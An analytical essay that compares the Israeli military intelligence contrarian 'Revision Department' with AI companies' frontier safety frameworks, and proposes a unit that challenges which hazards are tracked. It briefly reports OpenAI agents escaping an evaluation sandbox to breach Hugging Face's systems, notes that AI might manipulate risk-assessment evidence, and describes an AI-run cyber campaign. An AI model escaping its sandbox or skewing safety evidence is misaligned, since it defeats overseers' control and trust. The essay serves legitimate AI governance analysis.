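Retired Major General Sami Turgeman reviewed the quality of those investigations. He identified earlier signs that nobody had fully addressed, such as new means of breaching the barrier and changes to Hamas's artillery that made it better at hitting observation posts near the border. Another retired major general, Roni Numa, headed a panel on the handling of Jericho Wall. Its mandate covered officers but not politicians. ynet reported on the testimony before the panel had submitted its conclusions, so its report gives witnesses' accounts, not the panel's findings.

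According to that testimony, only two or three relatively junior NCOs in AMAN, including V, insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The Operations Directorate discussed the plan twice in 2022 but took no further measures because there was no new intelligence. In November that year, Southern Command devoted one page of a document of about 60 pages to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Some senior officers who saw the plan in 2023 did not know that AMAN had first found its core in 2018. Sources familiar with the discussions thought that officers might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five years.

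Any contrarian unit can argue only about information its organisation remembers having. An outsider with a few days could probably have compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of the plan, and the comparison would have counted against the idea that the plan was a distant aspiration.

Outside analysts put more weight on habits of argument. Bar-Yosef concludes that the research system's mechanisms for control and doubt failed in 2023, as they had in 1973, and that political leaders did not challenge the assessments either. His first conclusion seems too sweeping if it includes the Revision Department, whose warnings did raise doubts. Yossi Kuperwasser, in *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), thinks the services had enough information but judged it badly, and wants them to rethink how they train analysts and control their work. A Hoover Institution paper goes further and questions whether military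 officers, working in a military culture, are the right people to give national leaders strategic warning.

Shapira's article is the most useful source on why so few people objected. Every member of AMAN officially had a duty to state his opinion, and commanders held up Siman-Tov as a model. In practice, she writes, an unpopular opinion could bring ridicule or rejection, often in ways that were hard to pin down. A career system introduced in 2016 made this worse, because officers who did not reach lieutenant colonel could have to leave the military at about 35, and promotion depended heavily on their commanders' reports. Her evidence comes from her own years in AMAN and interviews with six retired senior officers, so she cannot say how common this was. The former lieutenant colonel who wrote for JNS adds that colleagues often dismissed people who challenged the main view as tedious or inexperienced.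 He says many specialists covered Lebanon and argued with one another, while Israel depended on a small group for its understanding of Hamas.

### A larger department, on paper

The only detailed report of changes to the Revision Department dates from early 2025, shortly before the military presented its investigations to the public. All Israel News, again relaying Army Radio, wrote that AMAN was significantly expanding the unit, extending its authority from the Research Division to the whole directorate, and raising the rank of its head to brigadier general.

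All Israel News also says that the unit's importance had declined over the years, though the unit had not shrunk, since it started with two officers. The wider authority is probably the most valuable of the changes, because it would let the department question how Unit 8200's reports reach analysts and what happens to an NCO's objection. More officers would give it some chance of finding a dossier like the one of 19 September. On this evidence, promotion matters less, because a colonel could already put his case before AMAN's director, and the rank of general would not have made the director believe him.

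It is unclear how much of this AMAN has carried out. Accounts of its reforms in 2026 do not mention the unit, though journalists writing about other subjects might easily leave it out. Israel National News reports twice as many intelligence officers in each battalion and new intelligence centres alongside fighting units. AMAN officials also told reporters that they must listen to those who challenge assumptions, however junior. But in a letter to the State Comptroller, the official auditor of public bodies, dozens of AMAN reservists complained of rigid thinking, silenced dissent and a lack of reform, according to ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

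On 4 October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V a certificate of appreciation in front of senior officers. Fabian (2026), in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7*, reports that Zamir praised her intellectual courage and said the military must not allow the "suppression of critical thinking". The military also said it would define issuing warnings as AMAN's core mission and prepare for surprise attacks based on what enemies can do rather than what they intend.

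If the military keeps to that last change, it will help the next person in V's position more than a certificate would. Officers who must plan for an enemy's capabilities cannot dismiss a rehearsed invasion because they think the enemy does not want war. But no army can prepare for everything its neighbours could do, so somebody will still have to judge intentions when deciding where to put troops, and the department will still have its old task.

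It is still unclear who read the department's papers and what they did next. In a March 2025 plan, the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) included "intelligence control", the Hebrew term for the department's function, in an audit of how the intelligence services work. Opposition leaders promised a state commission of inquiry after the October 2026 election. The Numa panel could not examine politicians, although the officer wrote in his letter that his warnings went to them too.

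## How AI companies choose the hazards they track, and who can object

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name the severe dangers they test for and say what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anyone who wants to challenge a developer's view of its own dangers can therefore start from a written statement of that view, which officers in Israel's Revision Department often lacked.

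Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first write a threat model, an account of how an AI capability could lead to severe harm, and use it to set thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Automated tests estimate how close each new model is to a threshold, and specialists can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and at the "Critical" level it also needs them during development.

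If a company leaves a danger off its list, that danger has no threshold for a model to reach in testing. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company treats a model that reaches none of the listed levels as an acceptable risk for release and further development. Google has other policies for other harms, but this one gives staff no reason to hold a model back over a danger it doesn't list.

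### What is on the lists

OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published the newer framework on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the hazards it tracks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The versions below appear to be the ones in force in December 2026.

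| Framework | Dangers tracked | Stated basis for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | The policy has no general test. Regular Risk Reports must give the criteria and cover at least these four |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five more areas are under research | The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy |
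| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, with a much lower bar than in the company's other framework |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Areas where early research suggests significant or severe risks are most likely. The company keeps looking for others |

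A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, which both other companies track. Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophes such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It handles legal duties that go further in separate documents, which may cover cyberattacks. But on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. The company said that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A challenger at Anthropic could reasonably ask whether an AI with that ability might destabilise global systems.

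### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has the most explicit test for adding a danger, and says it based the test partly on a framework by Meta. According to The Decoder, a danger must meet all five of the test's criteria, which include being plausible, severe and new. A danger is plausible if someone can describe a causal path to the harm, and severe if the harm would be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is new if nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.

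Measurability is the criterion most likely to exclude an important hazard. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to the research list, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information. OpenAI had decided that it could not test for these weapons properly, although they had not become less dangerous. An intelligence service that applied the same rule would stop assessing a country's intentions when it lost its agents there.

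OpenAI can fairly reply that a threshold nobody can measure will never trigger anything. It has also promised to develop threat models and tests for the dangers on its research list, and some of those dangers already affect what it must do. For example, the list includes a model's ability to carry out long attacks without human direction, and OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High in any tracked area.

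In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already had the right warning on file, as the State Department had in 1973, so a gap in its list of hazards does not seem to explain the attack. Its 2025 entry on cybersecurity warns that models able to get around sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs them, could undermine its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), written that November, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone.

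### Revising a list and revising a threshold

Companies change their lists fairly often. In October 2024 Anthropic added AI research to its thresholds. It also downgraded a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, because it no longer believed that the level of ability it had first considered called for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The current policy has no such promise, but Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which gives critics a more regular occasion to ask what the list is missing.

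OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year, and wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. This suggests that events prompted the rewrite more than the annual review did.

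A company can also keep a danger on its list but change how bad things must get before it acts. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways. The first is for a model to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to run at twice both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it, with the doubling plausibly due largely to automation.

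In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress decline. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools restore the old pace. AI would then account for half of all progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed under the test of speed, because its concern is runaway acceleration and it argues that the trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's original purpose, but someone more worried about how much of the research people still understand and supervise would draw the line earlier. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

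The change matters to outside critics because the same threshold helps determine when Anthropic must obtain an external review. Readers will miss the change if they check only whether automated research is still on the list.

### Persuasion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, included a category for the risk of dangerously persuasive AI. The company removed it in April 2025, writing that the framework dealt only with a specific definition of severe harm and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

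OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, but severity seems the most likely. Using an AI to swing a close election might kill no one, and economists would struggle to agree on the cost, so it could fall outside the definition of severe harm however persuasive the model was. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It supported a technical standard and state laws on showing where online content comes from, banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, and continued to investigate influence operations.

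These measures may well work better than tests before release, since the effect of an influence campaign depends on who runs it and whom it reaches. But how best to guard against a danger is a separate question from how severe it is. Criminals using a model to hack also calls for monitoring after release, and OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity. OpenAI's explanation does not address the strongest argument for keeping the entry, which was that a definition based on deaths and economic losses misses lasting damage to a country's politics.

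Fortune (2025) reported the next day that some experts welcomed the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, expressed concern about the changes. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that the company was downgrading or excluding important risks and that its log of changes was incomplete. This public criticism came after the decision, when OpenAI had less reason to reconsider.

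Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Its first framework, in May 2024, covered areas such as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, was the first to include thresholds for harmful manipulation, iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. These cover models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company had developed new evaluations for this capability.

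Google's decision weakens any argument that persuasion cannot be tested, although volunteers in a study may respond very differently from voters. It does not show that Google has the danger under control. In April 2026 the company introduced lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for machine learning research and misalignment, to catch significant risks before they become severe, but it did not introduce one for manipulation.

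Persuasion then returned to an OpenAI list for legal reasons. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code, so the framework includes harmful manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, counting risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

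Regulators got manipulation added to the list of hazards, but OpenAI calls its work on the subject "exploratory". The company describes three tiers of danger for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so staff have no published level of persuasiveness at which to act. It also still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand.

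A contrarian paper in April 2025 could have tested OpenAI's decision to remove the entry before the company made it. Its writer would have had to argue that political harm can be as severe as economic harm, and propose a way to measure political harm. If the company's leaders had still removed the entry, they would at least have had to explain why they rejected the argument.

### Who may question the list

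Most of the people AI companies ask to check their safety work are red-teamers, who test models and safeguards against the company's list of hazards but do not question the list. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, then compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it had offered rewards for the same work. It declared the goal met in October 2026, ahead of its deadline.

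Several groups do have the right to go further.

| Who | May they question the list? | Basis in the company's policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes | Approves threat models and recommends whether to change the framework |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Yes, if it chooses to | Can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision |
| Outside experts invited by OpenAI | Usually only indirectly | Test models and safeguards, or advise on the evidence |
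| Anthropic staff who comment on Risk Reports | Yes | Look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Advises the board on policy changes and can request an external review |
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Yes | Can publicly dispute a report's main claims |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance reviewer | No | Checks whether the company followed its own procedures |

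OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the most direct influence on a list of tracked hazards, but its members are company leaders. A member who argued that a danger was missing would also be criticising threat models the group had approved. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and makes the final decisions. Executives can also decide without consulting the group, so it cannot block a release by delaying its advice.

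The group also reviews each new model that falls under the framework, and OpenAI says it now releases models more often than ever. This creates a risk of the "current intelligence syndrome" described in the CIA's 1974 memo. People who must decide whether the next model can be released by a certain date will tend to spend more time on its scores for the three known dangers than on whether to track a fourth.

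The board committee is less exposed to this pressure and can ask for any information it needs. But it mostly sees what the executives show it, and it would have to suspect an omission before asking about it.

At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Its researchers can therefore attack both a model and the argument that it is safe. The current policy does not name the team or give it particular rights. It says only that Anthropic will seek comprehensive internal feedback on each Risk Report, focusing on possible weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. An objection that a danger is missing would count as such feedback.

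The rule for handling this feedback is one of the better protections in any of the frameworks. The feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After they approve the report, they must pass the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management. This rule would have helped Lieutenant Siman-Tov, because the directors should see an objection even if the executives reject it. However, nobody has to answer the objection, and the policy does not say who chooses the people to consult.

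Some of these reports explicitly defend the list of hazards. The argument about misaligned AI in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". A critic who thinks Anthropic has overlooked a way its models could cause a catastrophe can therefore dispute a specific claim.

The same section contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude has the same practical advantages as other AI advocates, but this assessment concerns how far people can trust models like itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind risk assessments. Claude could still notice a gap that people missed, and staff can check a suggested danger for themselves, but its agreement that nothing is missing should count for much less.

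### Outside reviewers

The best-known outside reviewer is METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. OpenAI says it may invite outside evaluators when it thinks a model needs deeper testing, and experts may give an opinion on the evidence that goes to the Safety Advisory Group. These outsiders therefore start from the dangers OpenAI already tracks. Google DeepMind says it may involve outside parties, including governments, where appropriate.

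Anthropic gives its external reviewers a wider task. They must say whether a Risk Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, and which of its key claims they dispute. They can also recommend ways to reduce risk. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish anything except confidential information. In October 2026 thezvi, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up METR's assessment of a Risk Report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR's assessment is more informative than either approval or automatic disagreement because METR was free to say both.

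A reviewer could use this right to say that a danger is missing, but there are two obstacles. First, Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out a great deal. Otherwise it is only working towards regular review. Second, Anthropic may send reviewers the report up to a week after the board receives it, and asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive has approved the report by then, so reviewers may be objecting to a decision the company has already taken. Anthropic says it will try to complete the review before the board completes its own.

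The Long-Term Benefit Trust can overcome the first obstacle. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The review can cover part of a report, so the trust could ask an outsider to examine only the choice of threat models. This is probably the strongest existing way to challenge Anthropic's list, but it depends on the trustees thinking to use it.

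Employees at both companies can also report violations of the frameworks, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation if they do. But leaving a danger off the list is not a violation, so these procedures give little help to an employee who thinks the list is wrong.

### The commitments of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Under the proposals,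 regulators could also block the training or release of a model.

Evaluators with that access would be outsiders who could see the evidence. Amodei wants them to judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate, and an incomplete list of hazards could make them inadequate. But if the evaluators' contract covers only whether the company is following its framework, they will have little reason to question the list. Their value to anyone who doubts the list depends on what the contract covers and whether they can publish their findings.

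On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. Audits could make companies more careful about keeping their promises, but if the standard is the company's own framework, an auditor can report that staff skipped a test for biological weapons and has no grounds to object that the framework contains no test for manipulation. Anthropic's existing yearly review has this limit in writing, since the reviewer looks at procedure and not at "substantive outcomes".

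The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to question their lists. Signatories must assess the four risks it names and follow a structured process to identify any other systemic risks their models could pose.

The company carries out this search itself, though. OpenAI says it has such processes, and the dangers in its Frontier Governance Framework are the same four that the code names. Perhaps nothing else qualified, or perhaps its staff started with the code's list and saw no need to look further. A reader cannot tell, because the framework does not describe any candidates that the staff considered and rejected. A short published list of rejected dangers, with reasons, would let outsiders challenge those decisions.

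Only the Safety Advisory Group, the company's executives, and the heads of functions such as security, preparedness and law can propose changes to this framework. OpenAI may consult outside experts but does not have to. Its lawyers oversee the updates and help decide when the yearly assessment should lead to one. They are well qualified to judge whether the list of tracked hazards satisfies the law, which is a narrower question than whether it leaves out something dangerous.

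## Whether an AI company could house such a unit

Several groups at the largest AI companies may question the hazard list, but none has the regular job of asking what it leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' published policies, scores most companies near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The policies mostly cover categories the companies chose in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Some commitments also seem to have weakened over time, and when a company does not publish its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made a sensible change or backed away from the commitment.

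### What others have proposed

Among published proposals, the closest to a contrarian unit is an internal audit function, a team that reports to the board on how well a company governs itself and controls its risks. Banks and listed companies normally have one. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should too, partly because dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing. He also gave the main reasons for doubt, which are that auditors slow other people's work, that they can lose their independence to senior managers, and that the function depends on individuals who can recognise a practice that doesn't work.

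*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a function could work in practice. Auditors would examine the models, the technical systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. The chief auditor would base a plan of work on the company's risk profile and submit it to the board for approval. An auditor could object that the risk profile is incomplete, but the company will mostly want to know whether it is controlling the risks it already tracks.

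Other proposals concern safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the team writing the case first search its own argument for "defeaters", the engineering term for reasons an argument might fail. The company then appoints "internal challengers", specialists who did not help build the case, to search for more. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines red-teaming more broadly, recommending that red-teamers examine a company's governance and the founding assumptions of its designs, and that managers, lawyers and risk staff be able to take part.

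None of these works proposes a standing unit to challenge the hazard list, though a lesser-known proposal may exist. The internal challengers come closest, but they need a safety case to critique, and nobody writes a safety case about a danger the company does not track.

### A draft charter

The first six clauses of the charter below carry over the rights that Gilboa listed for the Revision Department's officers. The last two are additions, because AMAN did not require written answers until 2008 and has never published the department's record.

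1. Subjects. The unit has three members, who choose which assessments to challenge. At least half of their formal challenges each year concern dangers that the company does not track.
2. No veto. No executive may stop, delay or rewrite a challenge. Security staff have five working days to remove details that would help someone cause harm.
3. Access. Members may read raw test results, incident reports and drafts as well as finished risk reports.
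4. Meetings. A member may attend any meeting where staff set a threshold, change the hazard list or decide on a release.
5. Readers. The unit sends each challenge to the chief executive and the board's safety committee on the same day. The committee may forward it to a regulator.
6. Protection. Nobody may punish a member for an honest challenge that proves wrong. The committee appoints members for three years, pays them in cash, and alone can remove them.
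7. Answers. The executive responsible for the list answers each challenge in writing within 30 days, or before the next major release if that is sooner, and says what evidence would change the answer.
8. Record. Every six months the company publishes the subject, date, answer and outcome of each challenge.

The right to choose subjects would work well at an AI company, since members could start from the company's published list of dangers instead of working out what their colleagues think. But publication also makes the list harder to change. AMAN's director could revise an assessment in private, while customers and regulators notice when a company adds a danger, and they may ask why it was missing and whether models already on sale pose it. An executive who agrees with the unit may therefore still prefer to study the danger quietly.

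Forbidding a veto protects the unit's ability to write a challenge, but sales pressure comes later, when somebody has to accept it. Accepting a contrary paper hurt an Israeli analyst's pride, but it may lose an AI company revenue, because under rules like OpenAI's a listed danger can hold up a release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a one-month delay uses up more than a quarter of that interval. Managers under that pressure could avoid a paper without vetoing it by releasing the model before anyone answers, so the deadline in clause 7 depends on the release date.

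Access and seats at meetings should be the easiest rights to grant. As Gomez and colleagues note about auditors, in-house staff work behind the company's existing security, so sensitive material does not have to leave the company. The difficulty is the amount of material to review. Michael's *Intelligence Supervision*, the English version of his review for the Israeli research institute INSS, reports the former officers' worry that the department was falling further behind the quantity of information and the technology that analysts use. Three people at an AI company could read only a tiny sample of what thousands of software agents do in a week.

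An AI company has no real equivalent to the Revision Department's right to write to national leaders. A prime minister could accept the department's view over AMAN's without harming any business, as Barak did over Lebanon, but a company's directors are responsible for the product that a challenge might delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, is a closer match, and a regulator would be closer still if it had staff who could judge the argument.

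Freedom from liability needs the most rewriting for an AI company. These companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a member of the unit who holds $1 million of them loses $30,000 if her warning causes a delay that lowers the price by 3 per cent. Paying her in cash would stop her from receiving more shares, but she would also have to sell the ones she already has. The colleagues who respond to her warnings would still hold shares.

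A company's unit would face a legal risk that Gilboa's officers did not. In a US civil case, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant internal documents. After an accident, the victims' lawyers could use one of the unit's written challenges to show that the company knew of the danger. Company lawyers will therefore be tempted to ask the unit to phone instead of writing, or to send its papers through them so that they can claim confidentiality, which would limit who reads the papers. The company's best protection is to answer each challenge promptly in writing, since a reasoned rejection looks much better in court than silence. But some executives would still conclude that it is safer not to have the unit, and only a law protecting honest internal warnings would fully address their concern.

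The hazards also change faster than a neighbouring army does. According to Gomez and colleagues, in August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed the operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work. A challenge that took a month to write and another to answer could be out of date before anyone acted on it. Members would have to send short papers early and withdraw them when the facts changed.

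### A memo on persuasion

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is a good case for trying out the charter. OpenAI could measure the danger, at least roughly. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion when it stopped testing for it. The company left the danger to its usage rules and Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, the framework's second tier.

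The best evidence for reopening the question came 14 months later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a non-political chat.

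The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for, had three weeks' notice and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, and they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

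In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the non-political chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The Israeli navy never answered Colonel Kashi's letter about coastal missiles. In the chapter by Sternberg and his colleagues, he recalled that the department was much worse at persuading than at analysing. A memo should therefore ask for something small that its readers can do at once. A unit at OpenAI might have written the invented memo below in July 2026. Like an *ipcha mistabra* paper, it starts with the view it opposes.

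> To the Safety Advisory Group, copied to the chief executive and the board's Safety and Security Committee, 1 July 2026. An answer is due by 31 July 2026. The company's view is that persuasion does not meet the criteria of the Preparedness Framework, and that usage rules and investigations of misuse are enough. We think persuasion should be a research category. The framework requires only the "potential to cause or contribute to severe harm", and we put nuclear weapons in that tier although we could not test for them properly. We can test for persuasion. In a large randomised study published last month, AI systems, including two of ours, changed opinions more than champion debaters did. They were also about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money. During an epidemic, someone could use a model to talk a large number of people out of a vaccine, and thousands could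 die. We do not know that a model could do this. Nobody has tested it on a health decision. Our entry on long-range autonomy already mentions "successful social engineering attacks", so we list the danger of a model deceiving people as part of an attack, but not the ability that makes the deception work. We ask the group to add the category, name someone to run it, and test our next major model against trained human persuaders, measuring opinions again after two weeks. We would change our minds if a trial showed that the effect had largely gone after two weeks, even when people talked to the model repeatedly.

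The Safety Advisory Group has to answer because it recommends changes to the framework. OpenAI has also promised to review the tracked dangers when it learns "significant new information", so the unit would be asking the company to follow an existing rule.

The group could settle the matter in two ways. It could accept, and name the person in charge and the date of the trial. Or it could refuse, explain which step from persuasive conversations to severe harm it thinks would fail, and say what result would make it reconsider. Replying that the company already bans political manipulation, or that its newer legal framework covers the subject, would not settle it, because neither fact bears on how dangerous the models are.

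The group would have good arguments for refusing. The study's participants were paid to take part in text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and most voters would not talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. The memo is also weakest on severity. Its epidemic is hypothetical, and persuading someone to change a rating about British policy is very different from persuading him to refuse a vaccine. Hackenburg and colleagues say that results may differ for higher-stakes decisions, including compliance with public health policy.

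Whether the danger is new is a closer call. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, its lead over them disappeared. Its advantage appears to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. So the AI probably has no rhetorical skill that people lack. But OpenAI's criterion also depends on whether anyone could already cause the same harm at that scale and cost. A million 14-minute conversations would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, or nearly 150 years of full-time work, while an operator with enough computing power could hold them in days.

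In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again and found that most of the effect had faded. Among people from the first three experiments who responded, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the human persuaders after four and a half months.

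The charter would require the unit to report this follow-up to the same readers, although it weakens the memo. A single conversation now looks less likely to have a lasting effect on a country's politics. The follow-up is less informative about elections, where an effect has to last only until polling day, and the researchers leave repeated conversations to future work. A fair outcome that autumn would have been to create a research category, with the two-week trial as its first task, and set no threshold yet. The critics of 2025 wanted more than that, but it would have been a public reason to keep investigating.

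### Four ways to arrange the challenge

Instead of housing a permanent unit, a company could appoint a devil's advocate case by case, using the criteria General Wilson proposed in 1975, such as how much harm a mistaken paper could do. It could also invite a panel of outsiders or share a unit with its competitors. A government could run one for all of them.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Cost | Chance of being heard |
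|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent internal unit | Moderate if the board controls pay and removal | High | Three salaries, plus the time of those who must answer | Good while the chief executive wants it, poor otherwise |
| Advocate on Wilson's triggers | Low, because managers choose a colleague | High, but only for the paper in question | A few weeks of one senior person's time per case | Good at the moment of decision, none if nothing triggers an appointment |
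| Outside panel | High if members have no financial ties | Limited by security rules | Fees, and staff time spent preparing documents | Better if members may publish, but their advice often comes late |
| Shared or government unit | High towards any one company | Low, unless a law grants it | Highest, but many companies or taxpayers share it | Low, unless a law requires an answer |

The smallest useful step is to appoint an advocate case by case, and to do so automatically whenever the company removes a danger from its list or raises a threshold. The company has to write something when it makes such a change, whereas a danger that nobody has listed usually produces no document to trigger an appointment. Under this rule, the removal of persuasion in April 2025 would have triggered one. Marchio records that even a former head of CIA analysis who doubted the idea thought it might have merit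 where the minority view, if it came true, would have very serious consequences for the United States.

Outsiders are better placed to notice what everybody inside takes for granted. Colby's staff wanted an outside mechanism in 1973 partly because long exposure to confrontations had dulled analysts' sense of danger. Similarly, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, someone who had helped to attack a safety case attributes one discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. But a company that fears leaks will show outsiders less. For audits, Gomez and colleagues prefer to have a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and decides what each may see. The same arrangement would suit a contrarian unit.

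Israel tried without success to set up a joint unit for its whole intelligence community, according to Michael, who says the function also failed inside the Mossad and the Shin Bet. AI companies compete with one another, which makes frank sharing less likely. But a shared unit would need few secrets if it only looked for what is missing from several public lists. In an afternoon, it could have compared how Google and OpenAI treat manipulation.

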